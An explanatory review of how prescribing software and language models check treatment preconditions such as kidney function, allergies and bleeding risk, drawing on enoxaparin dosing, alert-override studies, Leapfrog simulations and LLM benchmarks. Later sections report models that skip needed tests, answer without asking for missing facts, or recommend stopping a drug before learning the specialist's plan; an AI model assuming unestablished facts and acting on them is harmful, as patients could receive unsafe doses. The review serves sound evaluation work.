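# How AI clinical decision support checks, or skips, the preconditions of treatment

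## What a clinical precondition is and what checking it involves

A clinical precondition is a fact that someone must establish before a clinical action is safe or a test result can be interpreted. For example, a prescriber needs to know whether a patient is allergic to penicillin, because the drug can kill someone who is, and whether the patient's kidneys work poorly, because many drugs then build up in the body. An anaesthetist needs to know when the patient last ate. The meaning of a blood sugar reading also depends on whether the patient has fasted overnight or just eaten lunch. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists have long checked preconditions from memory and from the patient's chart, and software now does some of this checking.

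Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients advice about a particular patient's care. Older systems compare an order with rules that people wrote in advance, and may show a warning or impose a hard stop, a block that the person ordering cannot simply dismiss. Large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and generate text in response to requests, don't need these rules. A model may mention the right precondition because its training text contained it, but it may also leave it out. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to read a health record and place orders in it. If a model that only gives advice skips a check, a clinician still decides whether to act on the advice, whereas an agent that skips one can place the order itself.

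Medication errors do a great deal of harm, though estimates of it are imprecise. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which preventable harm from medicines affects around 5% of patients, with more than a quarter of the events severe or life-threatening. It also cites a World Health Organization estimate that medication errors cost about $42 billion a year worldwide. For the United Kingdom, it gives an estimated 8% of hospital admissions and between 1,700 and 22,000 deaths a year, a wide range that reflects how hard such deaths are to count. All these figures cover medication errors or medication harm in general, including picking the wrong drug from a shelf or failing to give a dose. Skipped checks cause some of this harm, but the figures do not count them separately.

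### One patient and her checks

A 78-year-old woman has a clot in a deep vein of the leg. She weighs 50 kg and has a blood creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, so a high level suggests that they are not removing it well. The proposed treatment is enoxaparin at treatment dose. Enoxaparin is an injected anticoagulant of the heparin family. It hinders clotting, which helps her but can also make her bleed.

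The clot is her diagnosis and the reason to treat her. If she disliked injections, that would be a preference, which she and her doctor would weigh against the merits of other drugs. Her kidney function is a precondition because the safe dose depends on it, whatever she prefers and however certain the diagnosis is.

Monitoring patients for harm that has already begun is also different from checking a precondition. In the boxed warning on the US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *Enoxaparin Sodium injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), the manufacturer tells clinicians to monitor patients frequently for signs of nerve damage, because bleeding around the spinal cord can cause permanent paralysis. The same warning tells them to consider the risk before a spinal procedure, and that instruction does concern a precondition.

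A precondition is a fact to establish before treatment. Checking it may reveal a contraindication, a patient characteristic that makes a treatment unsafe or inadvisable. Other results change the dose or timing but don't rule out the drug. Her case has examples of each.

| Fact to establish | What it can change | Where to find it | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy or earlier immune reaction to heparin | Can rule the drug out | Allergy list, old discharge letters, the patient herself | Slowly, though for an immune reaction the date matters |
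| Kidney function | Halves her daily dose | Recent creatinine, combined with age, weight and sex | Within days, or hours if she is acutely ill |
| Platelet count | A low count calls for close monitoring and may reveal an immune reaction | Full blood count | Within days once heparin treatment has begun |
| Active bleeding, or a high risk of it | Can rule the drug out | Examination, history, operation notes, scans | Within hours |
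| Recent or planned spinal procedure | Delays the drug or the procedure | Anaesthetic chart, procedure orders, theatre list | As soon as someone books or moves a procedure |

The kidney row affects her most directly. The ordinary treatment dose is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, or 50 mg twice a day for her. In severe kidney impairment, Sanofi-Aventis reduces this to 1 mg per kilogram once a day, and the European Medicines Agency's *Summary of Product Characteristics, Labelling and Package Leaflet* for enoxaparin contains the same reduction. The reduction applies when creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres per minute. By the usual formula hers is about 28, so the twice-daily order would give her double the recommended daily amount. The age of the blood test also matters, because a creatinine of 1.2 instead of 1.3 would put her clearance just above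 30 and return her to the full dose.

Some rows need more than a yes or no answer. Heparin occasionally provokes an immune reaction, heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, that destroys platelets and causes new clots. The European Medicines Agency rules out enoxaparin for anyone who has had this reaction within the past 100 days or who still has the antibodies in the blood, and advises extreme caution after an older episode without antibodies. An entry that reads "reaction to heparin", with no date or description, doesn't give enough information to complete the check. In an earlier US label, Sanofi-Aventis (2008) recommended periodic blood counts and close monitoring of any shortage of platelets, so one normal count before the first injection is not enough for the whole course.

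The bleeding contraindication also varies between documents. Sanofi's US material for doctors lists active major bleeding. The European text lists clinically significant active bleeding and conditions with a high risk of haemorrhage, including recent haemorrhagic stroke, a stomach or bowel ulcer, and recent surgery on the brain, spine or eye. A program that searches the record only for current bleeding would miss most of those conditions.

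The rows also depend on each other. For patients on treatment doses, the European Medicines Agency requires at least 24 hours between the last injection and placing a spinal needle or catheter, and tells doctors to consider at least 48 hours when creatinine clearance is between 15 and 30. So if someone misjudges this woman's kidney function, the interval before a lumbar puncture will probably be wrong too. The intervals are also uncertain. The agency notes that the drug's activity is still detectable when they end, and Sanofi-Aventis states in its boxed warning that the best timing is unknown.

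### The five steps of a check

Looking up a number is only part of a check. Whether a person, a set of rules or a language model does it, the check has five steps, and each can go wrong separately. For her kidney function, the steps are as follows.

1. Know that the condition applies. The prescriber has to know that the dose of enoxaparin depends on kidney function. Someone who does not will never look.
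2. Obtain the fact. Perhaps no laboratory has measured her creatinine this year, or the result sits in another hospital's system, or the person who typed the question into a chatbot left it out. It is then a missing fact, and the remedy is to ask for it or order the test.
3. Notice it. The creatinine may stand in the record, among several hundred other results, and play no part in the recommendation. That makes it an overlooked fact.
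4. Interpret it against a threshold. A creatinine of 1.3 looks only slightly raised, and in a large young man it might mean little. In a light woman of 78 it means severe impairment, but only a calculation shows this. The choice of threshold can matter as well: the European Medicines Agency does not recommend enoxaparin for clot treatment when clearance falls below 15, whereas the US dosing table has a single band for everything under 30.
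5. Let the result change the action. It is possible to work out a clearance of 28, write "severe renal impairment, use with caution", and order the full dose anyway.

A failure at any of the five steps can produce the same final answer, enoxaparin 50 mg every 12 hours. A reader who sees only that line cannot tell whether the prescriber lacked the rule, lacked the creatinine result, or had both and did not use them. These failures need different remedies. A better reference text helps with the first step but not the fifth, and a new blood test doesn't help if the system would overlook the result.

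Normand and colleagues asked a language model to find medication safety problems in the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England, and an experienced clinician graded its output. They counted 178 failures in 148 patients, and failures to apply knowledge to the patient's context outnumbered factual errors by about six to one. Their categories do not exactly match the five steps, but a factual error about a medicine belongs roughly to the first, so in this setting most failures came at later steps. The study provides less evidence about the second step, because the researchers supplied each record and the model did not have to find it.

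### Right answers from skipped checks

A skipped check is a recommendation or order made without establishing one of its preconditions, whether or not harm follows. Most skipped checks are harmless. For example, a fit man of 40 with a clot in the leg usually has healthy kidneys, so a system that never looks at kidney function will be correct to order 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours for him. But it will order the same for the woman of 78, even if her kidneys can't clear that dose safely.

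Suppose one patient in a hundred has a condition that rules out a certain drug, and a program prescribes the drug without checking for that condition. Its orders would be right 99 times in a hundred, and it would get a perfect score on a test of 50 ordinary cases about three times in five. That score would not distinguish it from a program that always checks, yet in a health service that treats 100,000 such patients, the program that skips the check would prescribe the drug to about 1,000 people who should not have it. A human prescriber who forgets to check will probably remember with the next patient, but software with a gap in its procedure is likely to repeat the omission wherever it runs.

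A correct conclusion can also rest on a fact that nobody established. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of step-by-step medical reasoning with errors planted at known places, including missing prerequisites and missing safety checks. In one example, the fifth step contains an invented result for AFP, a blood protein that helps doctors identify certain tumours. Two later steps depend on that result, but the reasoning still reaches the correct diagnosis, immature teratoma, so a grader who checked only the answer would miss the error.

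Bad outcomes are also an unreliable guide to whether a check was skipped. A patient can bleed even when every check was done properly, and the European Medicines Agency warns that following the recommended delays around a spinal puncture does not guarantee that she won't bleed. The fault in a skipped check therefore lies in how someone reached the decision, and the patient's later course, good or bad, is weak evidence of it.

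### When a check should not hold up treatment

Checks take time, and in some emergencies the delay does more harm than the missing fact is likely to do. The clearest case is acute ischaemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. Thrombolytics, drugs that dissolve the clot, can limit disability if given early, usually within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms, and the sooner the better. They can also cause bleeding in the brain, which is an obvious reason to test the patient's blood first.

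The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With AIS* (Prabhakaran, 2026), the current guideline of the American Heart Association and American Stroke Association, requires some tests before a thrombolytic is given but not others. Clinicians should measure blood glucose first. Very low or very high glucose, typically under 50 or over 400 mg/dL, can produce symptoms that look like a stroke, so clinicians also need the reading to interpret the examination. If the glucose is badly out of range, they correct it and examine the patient again, and if disabling symptoms persist, they give the thrombolytic. A brain scan to exclude bleeding must also come before the drug. Within the 4.5-hour window, it is reasonable not to wait for the platelet count and clotting tests when there is no reason to suspect an abnormal result. Treatment also should not wait for an MRI scan to look for microbleeds,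 which are tiny traces of earlier bleeding.

The recommendation on glucose is in the strongest class and the one on clotting tests is a grade weaker, and both rest on non-randomised studies. The reasoning behind the difference weighs the benefit of a test against the delay it causes. Waiting for a result is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than *d*, where *p* is the chance that the test would reveal a danger, *h* is the harm the clinician would avoid by knowing of it, and *d* is the harm the delay does to the patient. A finger-prick glucose reading takes moments, so *d* is close to zero. A clotting test has to go through a laboratory while brain tissue dies, and *p* is small in a patient with no history of bleeding or anticoagulant treatment.

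To apply the "no reason to suspect" exception, someone still has to check whether the patient takes an anticoagulant or has a known blood disorder, though this check is much faster. If the 78-year-old woman had a stroke the day after an enoxaparin injection, the injection would be a reason for suspicion, and the exception would not cover her.

Enoxaparin has a milder exception. Sanofi-Aventis asks clinicians to evaluate every patient for a bleeding disorder before treatment, unless treatment is urgently needed. That exception does not justify ignoring her kidney function, because her creatinine is already in her record and checking it would not delay treatment. A hospital program that made these checks would need to include the exceptions as well as the rules. Blocking a thrombolytic until a routine clotting test came back would also be an error, possibly one more harmful to the stroke patient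 than skipping the test.

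## Rule-based checks in prescribing software

Prescribers in most hospitals now enter their orders on a computer, which checks each order against a set of rules before it goes through. Each rule links a drug to a coded fact about the patient, such as an entry on the allergy list, and to a warning. Most US hospitals buy the rules from a specialist company, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). The hospitals install the rules in a health record system, usually from a different vendor, and decide which alerts to switch on. The five steps of a check are therefore divided among several parties. The company supplies the knowledge that a precondition applies, staff enter the facts in the record, and the software finds those facts and compares them with the precondition. The clinician decides whether the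 result changes the order.

### An allergy check

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the drug allergy check at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, which has 1,306 beds. When a prescriber orders a drug, the software checks the patient's allergy list for one of three kinds of match. In a definite match, the ordered drug is on the list. In a probable match, the list contains a different drug from the same class, such as morphine when the order is for codeine. In a possible match, the two drugs come from different classes that the drug database places in one allergen group, such as the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim. Any match halts the order and displays a warning, which the prescriber can either accept or override with a reason picked from a menu.

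Suppose the allergy list of the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot contains "heparin". Enoxaparin has a different name, so a rule that looked only for definite matches would let the order through. A class match would catch the order if the database puts both drugs in one class. But matching by class and group also produces most of the alerts that clinicians don't want. The Birmingham software issued 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any, and only 9.7% were definite matches.

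The software compares codes, such as the one it stores when a nurse picks heparin from a menu. If a doctor instead writes in a discharge letter that the patient's platelets fell on a blood thinner, a rule that reads only the coded list has nothing to match and fires no alert. The same can happen when someone types the drug's name into the allergy list as free text, unless the software converts the text into a code. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) describes the coded allergy field as rarely informative, with the timing and severity of reactions often available only in letters and notes. It is hard to know how many alerts fail to fire for this reason, because studies of alerts, including the one in Birmingham, start from the alerts that fired.

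### A kidney-dose check

A kidney check needs more facts and a calculation. When a doctor orders enoxaparin 50 mg every 12 hours for the same woman, the software looks up her latest creatinine, age, weight and sex. The usual formula for creatinine clearance subtracts her age from 140, multiplies by her weight, divides by 72 times the creatinine, and multiplies by 0.85 because she is a woman:

(140 − 78) × 50 × 0.85 ÷ (72 × 1.3) ≈ 28 millilitres per minute

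This is below enoxaparin's threshold of 30, so the software warns that the dose is too high. Thresholds vary by drug. The outpatient system that Cho and colleagues studied in *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* used a threshold of 50 for the diabetes drug metformin and 30 for the diuretic hydrochlorothiazide.

Some alerts also let physicians do more than accept or override them. *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* (Davis, 2005) describes laboratory alerts that Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005) tested in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*. A physician who received one could proceed with the order, revise it, stop it, or order more laboratory tests.

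If the record contains no creatinine result, the software can't calculate clearance. A rule that only warns when clearance is below 30 then does nothing, and the doctor sees the same screen as for a patient with healthy kidneys. A designer can add a rule that prompts the doctor to order a blood test when the patient has no recent creatinine result, but must then decide what counts as recent.

Co and colleagues report that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in the coded problem list, so alerts about drugs that harm a fetus may not fire even though the software includes them. Missing data can also cause useless alerts. One reason clinicians gave for overriding dose alerts was that the alert depended on the patient's weight, which was missing from the record (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*).

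An old result is harder to notice because the formula still gives an answer. If the woman's latest creatinine were 0.9, from a check-up last year, her clearance would come out at about 41 and no alert would fire. An old weight of 65 kg would have the same effect, even with today's creatinine. A new result can also mislead. Cho and colleagues examined overridden kidney alerts and found that most of the overrides they considered appropriate involved a temporary drop or fluctuation in clearance.

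### The quality of allergy records

An allergy check can work as designed and still give bad advice, because many recorded allergies are not real. Elkhalifa and colleagues report that about one in ten hospital patients has a penicillin allergy on record, and that fewer than one in ten of those records reflect a clinically significant allergy. Among 1,000 inpatients, about 100 would have the label, and if doctors ordered penicillin for all 100, more than 90 of the alerts would be false alarms (flags on orders that contain no error). Many of the labels began with a childhood rash, a stomach upset or a relative's report that nobody investigated, and have stayed in the record for decades.

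Mistaken penicillin allergy labels harm patients. Doctors who avoid penicillin often prescribe more toxic antibiotics, such as vancomycin or clindamycin, and patients with the label have more *Clostridioides difficile* infections, more infections after surgery and longer hospital stays. Staff rarely trace these harms to an alert, whereas a severe reaction in a truly allergic patient is obvious at once, so hospitals have a strong incentive to keep doubtful labels.

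Allergists can test an allergy label by taking a detailed history, pricking the skin with the drug and giving a supervised dose. They remove the label if the patient tolerates the dose. There are far too few allergists to test everyone, but a short questionnaire called PEN-FAST helps other clinicians find low-risk patients who can go straight to the supervised dose. Its developers derived and validated it in more than 600 adults, and fewer than 1% of the low-risk group reacted. In an Asian cohort it separated allergic from non-allergic patients only modestly, with an area under the curve of 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

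Opioids have a similar problem. In *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015) analysed 342,338 opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals from 2004 to 2013 and found that 38.2% of the reactions were non-immune effects such as stomach upset. A doctor may want to know that morphine makes a patient sick, but this side effect is rarely a reason to refuse all opioids.

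Patients' later treatment can help identify doubtful entries. Masud and colleagues found that in 70% of alerts the patient had already received the same drug, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was listed. They suggest that software could suppress many such alerts. This seems reasonable for a patient who took amoxicillin without trouble last winter, but a record of a dose does not show that the patient tolerated it. For someone with heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, an earlier course of heparin may have caused the reaction. Clinicians rarely used the alert to report a bad entry, choosing "Allergy information not correct" for only 469 of about 100,000 overrides.

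### Tests with simulated patients

The main test of these systems in the United States comes from the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that surveys hospitals on safety and publishes the results. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes how a hospital enters invented patients into its live system, with their diagnoses, laboratory results and other details. A clinician then enters unsafe orders for them and records every warning or block. Experts wrote the orders, and almost all are based on real incidents in which a drug injured or killed a patient. The score is the percentage of unsafe orders that bring up a correct warning or block. The test also includes harmless orders and disqualifies hospitals that report too many alerts on them, so a system cannot get a perfect score by warning about everything.

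Classen and colleagues analysed 8,657 yearly results from 2,314 hospitals. The mean score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so about a third of the unsafe orders still went through without a proper warning. They separated basic checks, such as allergies and interactions between two drugs, from advanced ones, such as laboratory results and diagnoses. Basic checks averaged 85.6% in 2018 and advanced checks 46.1%. Allergy checks scored highest, at 98.4%.

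That study gives no separate figure for kidney dosing. The closest figure comes from *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023), which covers 112 hospitals in 2017 and 2018. Drug-laboratory checks, which include kidney function, scored 52.4%, compared with 98.1% for allergy checks. They also include other laboratory results, such as potassium, so the score for kidney function alone could be higher or lower.

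One explanation is that advanced checks are harder to build. An allergy check compares two codes, whereas a kidney check needs several current facts, a formula and a threshold for each drug. But Co and colleagues' results suggest that hospitals' own settings also matter a great deal. They tested a commercial set of rules, Medi-Span, with every alert switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals that had installed the same product averaged 65.7% in 2018, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%. The full product caught every order that was unsafe for the patient's age, while the hospitals caught 22%. Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which would benefit if the fault lay in the installation. The study also left out laboratory checks, so the gap for kidney dosing may be different. Still, some hospitals scored 100% with the same product, which would be impossible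 if the rules themselves were the main limit.

The newest results are better but still uneven. Becker's Hospital Review's *What’s driving hospitals’ medication safety advances?* reports that about 88% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard in autumn 2024. It compares this with 65.6% in 2018, which is also the mean score in Classen and colleagues' data, so it may be comparing a pass rate with an average and overstating the improvement. To meet the standard, a hospital's software only has to warn about 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026). Co and colleagues cite 2024 scores ranging from 26% to 89% in a group of 16 hospitals with the same record system and the same rules.

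Leapfrog has since dropped allergy checks from the score because hospitals did so well on them. Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) lists eight categories, and the laboratory checks still include kidney function. One category now contains trivial drug combinations that should not trigger a warning, since every unnecessary alert gives clinicians one more to dismiss.

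The test barely measures how the software handles missing facts, because the invented patients' records already include the relevant laboratory results. The closest category is drug monitoring, which tests whether the software prompts for the right blood tests when someone orders a drug such as warfarin. The score for this category across the 112 hospitals was 32.6%. The test also counts a warning as a success whether or not a clinician would act on it.

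### Overrides and alert fatigue

Clinicians override most alerts. Prescribers in Birmingham overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts in 2023, and 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues that they often expect a false alarm and choose the menu's default reason for overriding it. This is alert fatigue, in which people who have seen many irrelevant warnings dismiss new ones out of habit, including the important ones.

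An override can be the right decision, though, such as when the allergy record is wrong. To tell justified overrides from mistakes, researchers have pharmacists or doctors review patients' charts and judge each override against agreed criteria. Poly and colleagues collected 23 studies of overrides. Three of them assessed overrides of both allergy and kidney alerts, and the study by Cho and colleagues covered kidney alerts alone.

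| Setting | Allergy alerts overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate | Kidney alerts overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 83.6% | 83.4% | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Intensive care, 2009–2011 | 46.3% | 94% | 74.4% | 27% |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 | 77.4% | 92% | 78.0% | 12% |
| Outpatients, 2009–2011 (Cho and colleagues) | not studied | not studied | 78.2% | 29.4% |

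An override rate means little by itself, as the third row shows. Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often. But if the reviewed overrides were typical, clinicians inappropriately overrode only about 6 in 100 allergy alerts, compared with about 69 in 100 kidney alerts. Most overridden allergy alerts in that setting were unwarranted, whereas overriding a kidney alert usually meant skipping a needed check. In the newer intensive care study, however, 87.5% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate. Closer monitoring might explain the difference, but the older study was also in intensive care, so differences in the rules or the reviewers' criteria are just as plausible.

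The reassuring allergy results do not hold everywhere either. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that allergy alerts were among those that clinicians in two Saudi hospitals most often overrode inappropriately. The hospitals' inpatient software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered.

Prescribers may pay less attention to kidney alerts because they see so many other alerts. In the outpatient clinics that Cho and colleagues studied, kidney alerts made up 4,120 of 197,288 alerts, or about 2%. The 40 prescribers who each received more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the other prescribers overrode about 70%. This fits with alert fatigue, though prescribers who see more patients with kidney disease might also have better reasons to override.

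### A trial of a nearly hard stop

Hospitals can make warnings harder for clinicians to ignore. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose warfarin, an anticoagulant, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim. Taking the two together makes bleeding much more likely, so a prescriber needs to know whether the patient is taking one before ordering the other.

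The trial ran at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007 and randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two groups. When a clinician in the intervention group ordered the combination, the software blocked the order. Penn Medicine, the university's health organisation, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians could still override the block by certifying that the patient needed both drugs, a step made deliberately inconvenient. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* reports that clinicians had to call the pharmacy to override it. The two sources differ on the control group. Penn Medicine says that a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at the hospitals, while HCPLive says that clinicians saw a pop-up warning that was easy to override.

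The block had a large effect on prescribing. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the intervention group, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) were successful, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The measure covers only prescribing, so it doesn't show how many bleeds the block prevented.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because treatment had been delayed for four patients in the intervention group, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people".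 The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block so likely to work that it would be unethical to leave the control group without it.

The rule correctly identified the drug combination but had no information about why a particular patient might need both drugs, as some patients with HIV do. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at its hospitals receive the combination. Leapfrog's 2025 guidance now advises an alert for these two drugs, not a hard stop, and reserves hard stops for orders whose risk always outweighs the benefit. Its examples include injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal fluid, which can be fatal. Co and colleagues describe how some hospitals prevent that error without an alert, by removing the spinal route from the order menu. Designers of gates for language models will also have to choose between a warning and a block.

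### Where rules are dependable

Rules improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies, and almost all found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of those that measured patient outcomes also found a benefit, and the one study of kidney dosing provided particularly strong evidence. The high override rates are therefore a reason to remove bad alerts, but not to abandon rules.

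Rules are most dependable when the relevant facts are coded, current and correct, and the right action is nearly the same for every patient. A program applies thresholds, such as the one for enoxaparin, the same way at any hour. But it can't determine whether a childhood rash was really an allergy, or whether last year's creatinine still describes a patient who is now acutely ill. It also won't prompt for a missing creatinine measurement unless someone has written a rule for that.

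## When the needed fact is missing

Unlike rule-based software, a language model can prompt the user for any missing fact in ordinary words, and it can search the patient's record first if it has access. It can also skip both steps and write a recommendation that reads just as it would if it had the fact.

### Four responses to a missing fact

Suppose a junior doctor tells a chatbot about the 78-year-old woman with the leg clot and asks for the treatment dose of enoxaparin. The doctor gives the woman's weight, 50 kg, but not her creatinine, so the chatbot can't tell whether her clearance is above or below 30. It can respond in four ways.

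| Response | What the model does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Asks for her latest creatinine and the date of the test | Takes another turn, and the doctor may not know |
| Look it up | Searches her record for a recent result | Needs access, and the record may contain no result or only an old one |
| Give conditional advice | Recommends 50 mg every 12 hours if her clearance is 30 or more, and 50 mg once a day if it is lower | The doctor has to finish the check |
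| Assume and proceed | Recommends 50 mg every 12 hours | If her kidneys work poorly, she gets twice the recommended daily amount |

The first three responses are sound because they leave the dose undecided until someone has established her kidney function, but they suit different situations. A doctor with the laboratory results on another screen can use the conditional answer at once. A patient at home who asks whether she can take ibuprofen probably can't use an answer that depends on her clearance, so asking whether a doctor has ever told her she has kidney disease would help more.

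Conditional advice also has to be specific. "Use with caution in renal impairment" doesn't tell the doctor at what level of kidney function to change the dose, or what to change it to. Having the model look up the missing fact is the least work for the user, but the search may find nothing. The model then has to ask the user or give conditional advice, because finding nothing about a patient's kidneys doesn't show that they are healthy.

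Assuming the missing fact is known is unsound and hard to notice. A model that assumes normal kidney function usually gives the dose for a typical patient without stating the assumption. Assuming poor kidney function would not solve the problem either. Halving the dose just in case would protect this woman, but it would give a patient with healthy kidneys too little enoxaparin to treat the clot.

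### Models that had to request tests

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of whether models look up what they need, described in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. They used the records of 2,400 patients who came to an American emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, an inflamed gallbladder or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the bowel). A model first received only the history of the illness. It could then request a physical examination, particular laboratory tests or scans, and a program returned the results from the record. When the model stopped making requests, it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

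The three models, all built on Meta's Llama 2, often stopped gathering information too early. Guidelines for all four conditions call for a physical examination. Llama 2 Chat requested one for 98.1% of patients, OASST for 87.7%, and WizardLM for only 63.9%. None consistently ordered the necessary laboratory tests, although the patients' own doctors had ordered tests in every required category. OASST requested pancreatic enzymes, the main blood test for pancreatitis, for only 56.5% of patients with the disease.

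Hager and colleagues also ran a version in which the models received all the information at the start. When the models had to request it themselves, Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8% to 45.5%, OASST's from 67.8% to 54.9%, and WizardLM's from 65.1% to 53.9%.

Skipped tests probably explain only part of that loss, because the models also used results badly. They often failed to classify a result as low, normal or high, even when given the normal range. Some diagnoses improved when the researchers withheld information. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy in diagnosing inflamed gallbladders rose by 18.5 percentage points when it was given only the scan reports instead of everything. So a model that requested every required test might not have done much better.

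The models are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the rules on using the patient data prevented the researchers from testing GPT-4. The scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the design is still useful because a test that supplies every fact at the start can't detect a model that would not have looked for them.

### Models that could ask the patient

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models ask questions. The model under test received multiple-choice medical questions that normally come with a full case description, but with the description cut to the patient's age, sex and main complaint. A second language model played the patient and answered questions from the full description. At each turn, the model under test could ask a question or choose its final answer.

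When the researchers did not offer the option of asking for more information, the models always answered without asking. When the models had that option, they still asked nothing in most cases, and their accuracy was on average 11.3% lower, in relative terms, than when they had to answer at once from the same few facts. On the exam questions, for example, GPT-3.5 scored 55.8% with the full case, 45.6% with the opening facts alone, and 42.2% with the opening facts and the option to ask.

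GPT-3.5 was less accurate when it could ask questions than when it answered at once. Li and colleagues found that it often repeated questions during these conversations or asked for information that the case description did not contain. Removing either kind of exchange raised accuracy by about two points. Removing the repeats and rewriting the conversation as a paragraph raised it by 5.7 points, which was enough to exceed its score when it answered at once. The patient's answers had been useful, but GPT-3.5 had trouble extracting them from a dialogue.

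The researchers then separated deciding whether to ask from choosing the question. In the best version, the model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and wrote down its reasons. It did this three times and asked another question if the average rating was too low. This raised accuracy by 22.3% over the simple version and closed about half of the gap between the opening facts and the full case. In one example, the model identified two missing preconditions, writing that the patient had listed current medicines but had not mentioned liver disease or allergies. It then asked about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine, which are signs of liver trouble, but not about allergies.

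Li and colleagues also noticed that models with little information tended to choose the most common option rather than one that suited the patient. That strategy works fairly often. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a model that was not allowed to ask questions chose the correct answer in 86% to 91% of cases with full information and 58% to 69% with limited information, though many of its correct answers in the limited-information cases rested on facts that nobody had established.

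### What newer models do

Current models do ask questions, but they differ greatly in how often. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested GPT 5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B on 50 synthetic patients, showing each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the evidence about each patient. In each of the 200 resulting situations, the model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. It did not know how much evidence was missing, so it had to judge from the clinical details whether it had enough.

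In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose different actions. Qwen asked for more information most often, in 80% of cases when it had a quarter of the evidence. Gemini moved quickly to a diagnosis, giving one in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence. GPT deferred to a clinician more often than Gemini did. A hospital that replaced one of these models with another could therefore get a very different safety policy without changing its instructions.

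A model that decides to ask a question may still choose the wrong one. After Qwen decided to ask, it picked one question from a list of those still unanswered. Yang and Wu compared its choices with questions picked at random for the same patients. Qwen reached a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of 105 cases with its own question and in 38.1% with a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen's own questions seemed to make it more likely to give a diagnosis, but the diagnoses it gave were right about as often, 64.8% of the time with its own questions and 66.7% with random ones.

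The study covers diagnosis, not treatment, and Yang and Wu had no expert judgements of when asking was the right choice. They also ran GPT with its reasoning switched off, which may have affected its behaviour. Even so, the results contrast clearly with Li and colleagues' 2024 study, in which models mostly asked nothing. But on MedQAbstain, another 2026 benchmark that Yang and Wu cite, models still often committed to an answer even when they had an explicit option to abstain. OpenAI's HealthBench gives models credit for seeking missing context.

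### Acting on an incomplete record

Most of this evidence comes from invented patients or exam questions. Normand and colleagues instead used real records of NHS patients in north-west England, and found 178 failures in 148 of 277 patients. Their main system was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It had to list each patient's medication problems and propose a specific action to resolve them.

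The system flagged all 206 patients whom the reviewing clinician judged to need a change, and correctly did not flag 59 of the 71 who didn't need one. But it got both the problems and the action right for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

In 42 patients the system acted before gathering information it needed. One of them was taking methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for a rheumatological disease, along with the painkiller naproxen, which can raise the level of methotrexate in the body. The system correctly identified the interaction, but it recommended withholding the methotrexate without first finding out the specialist's plan. The clinician objected that specialists manage this drug and that stopping it could bring on a relapse of a serious disease, so the right step was to contact the rheumatologist.

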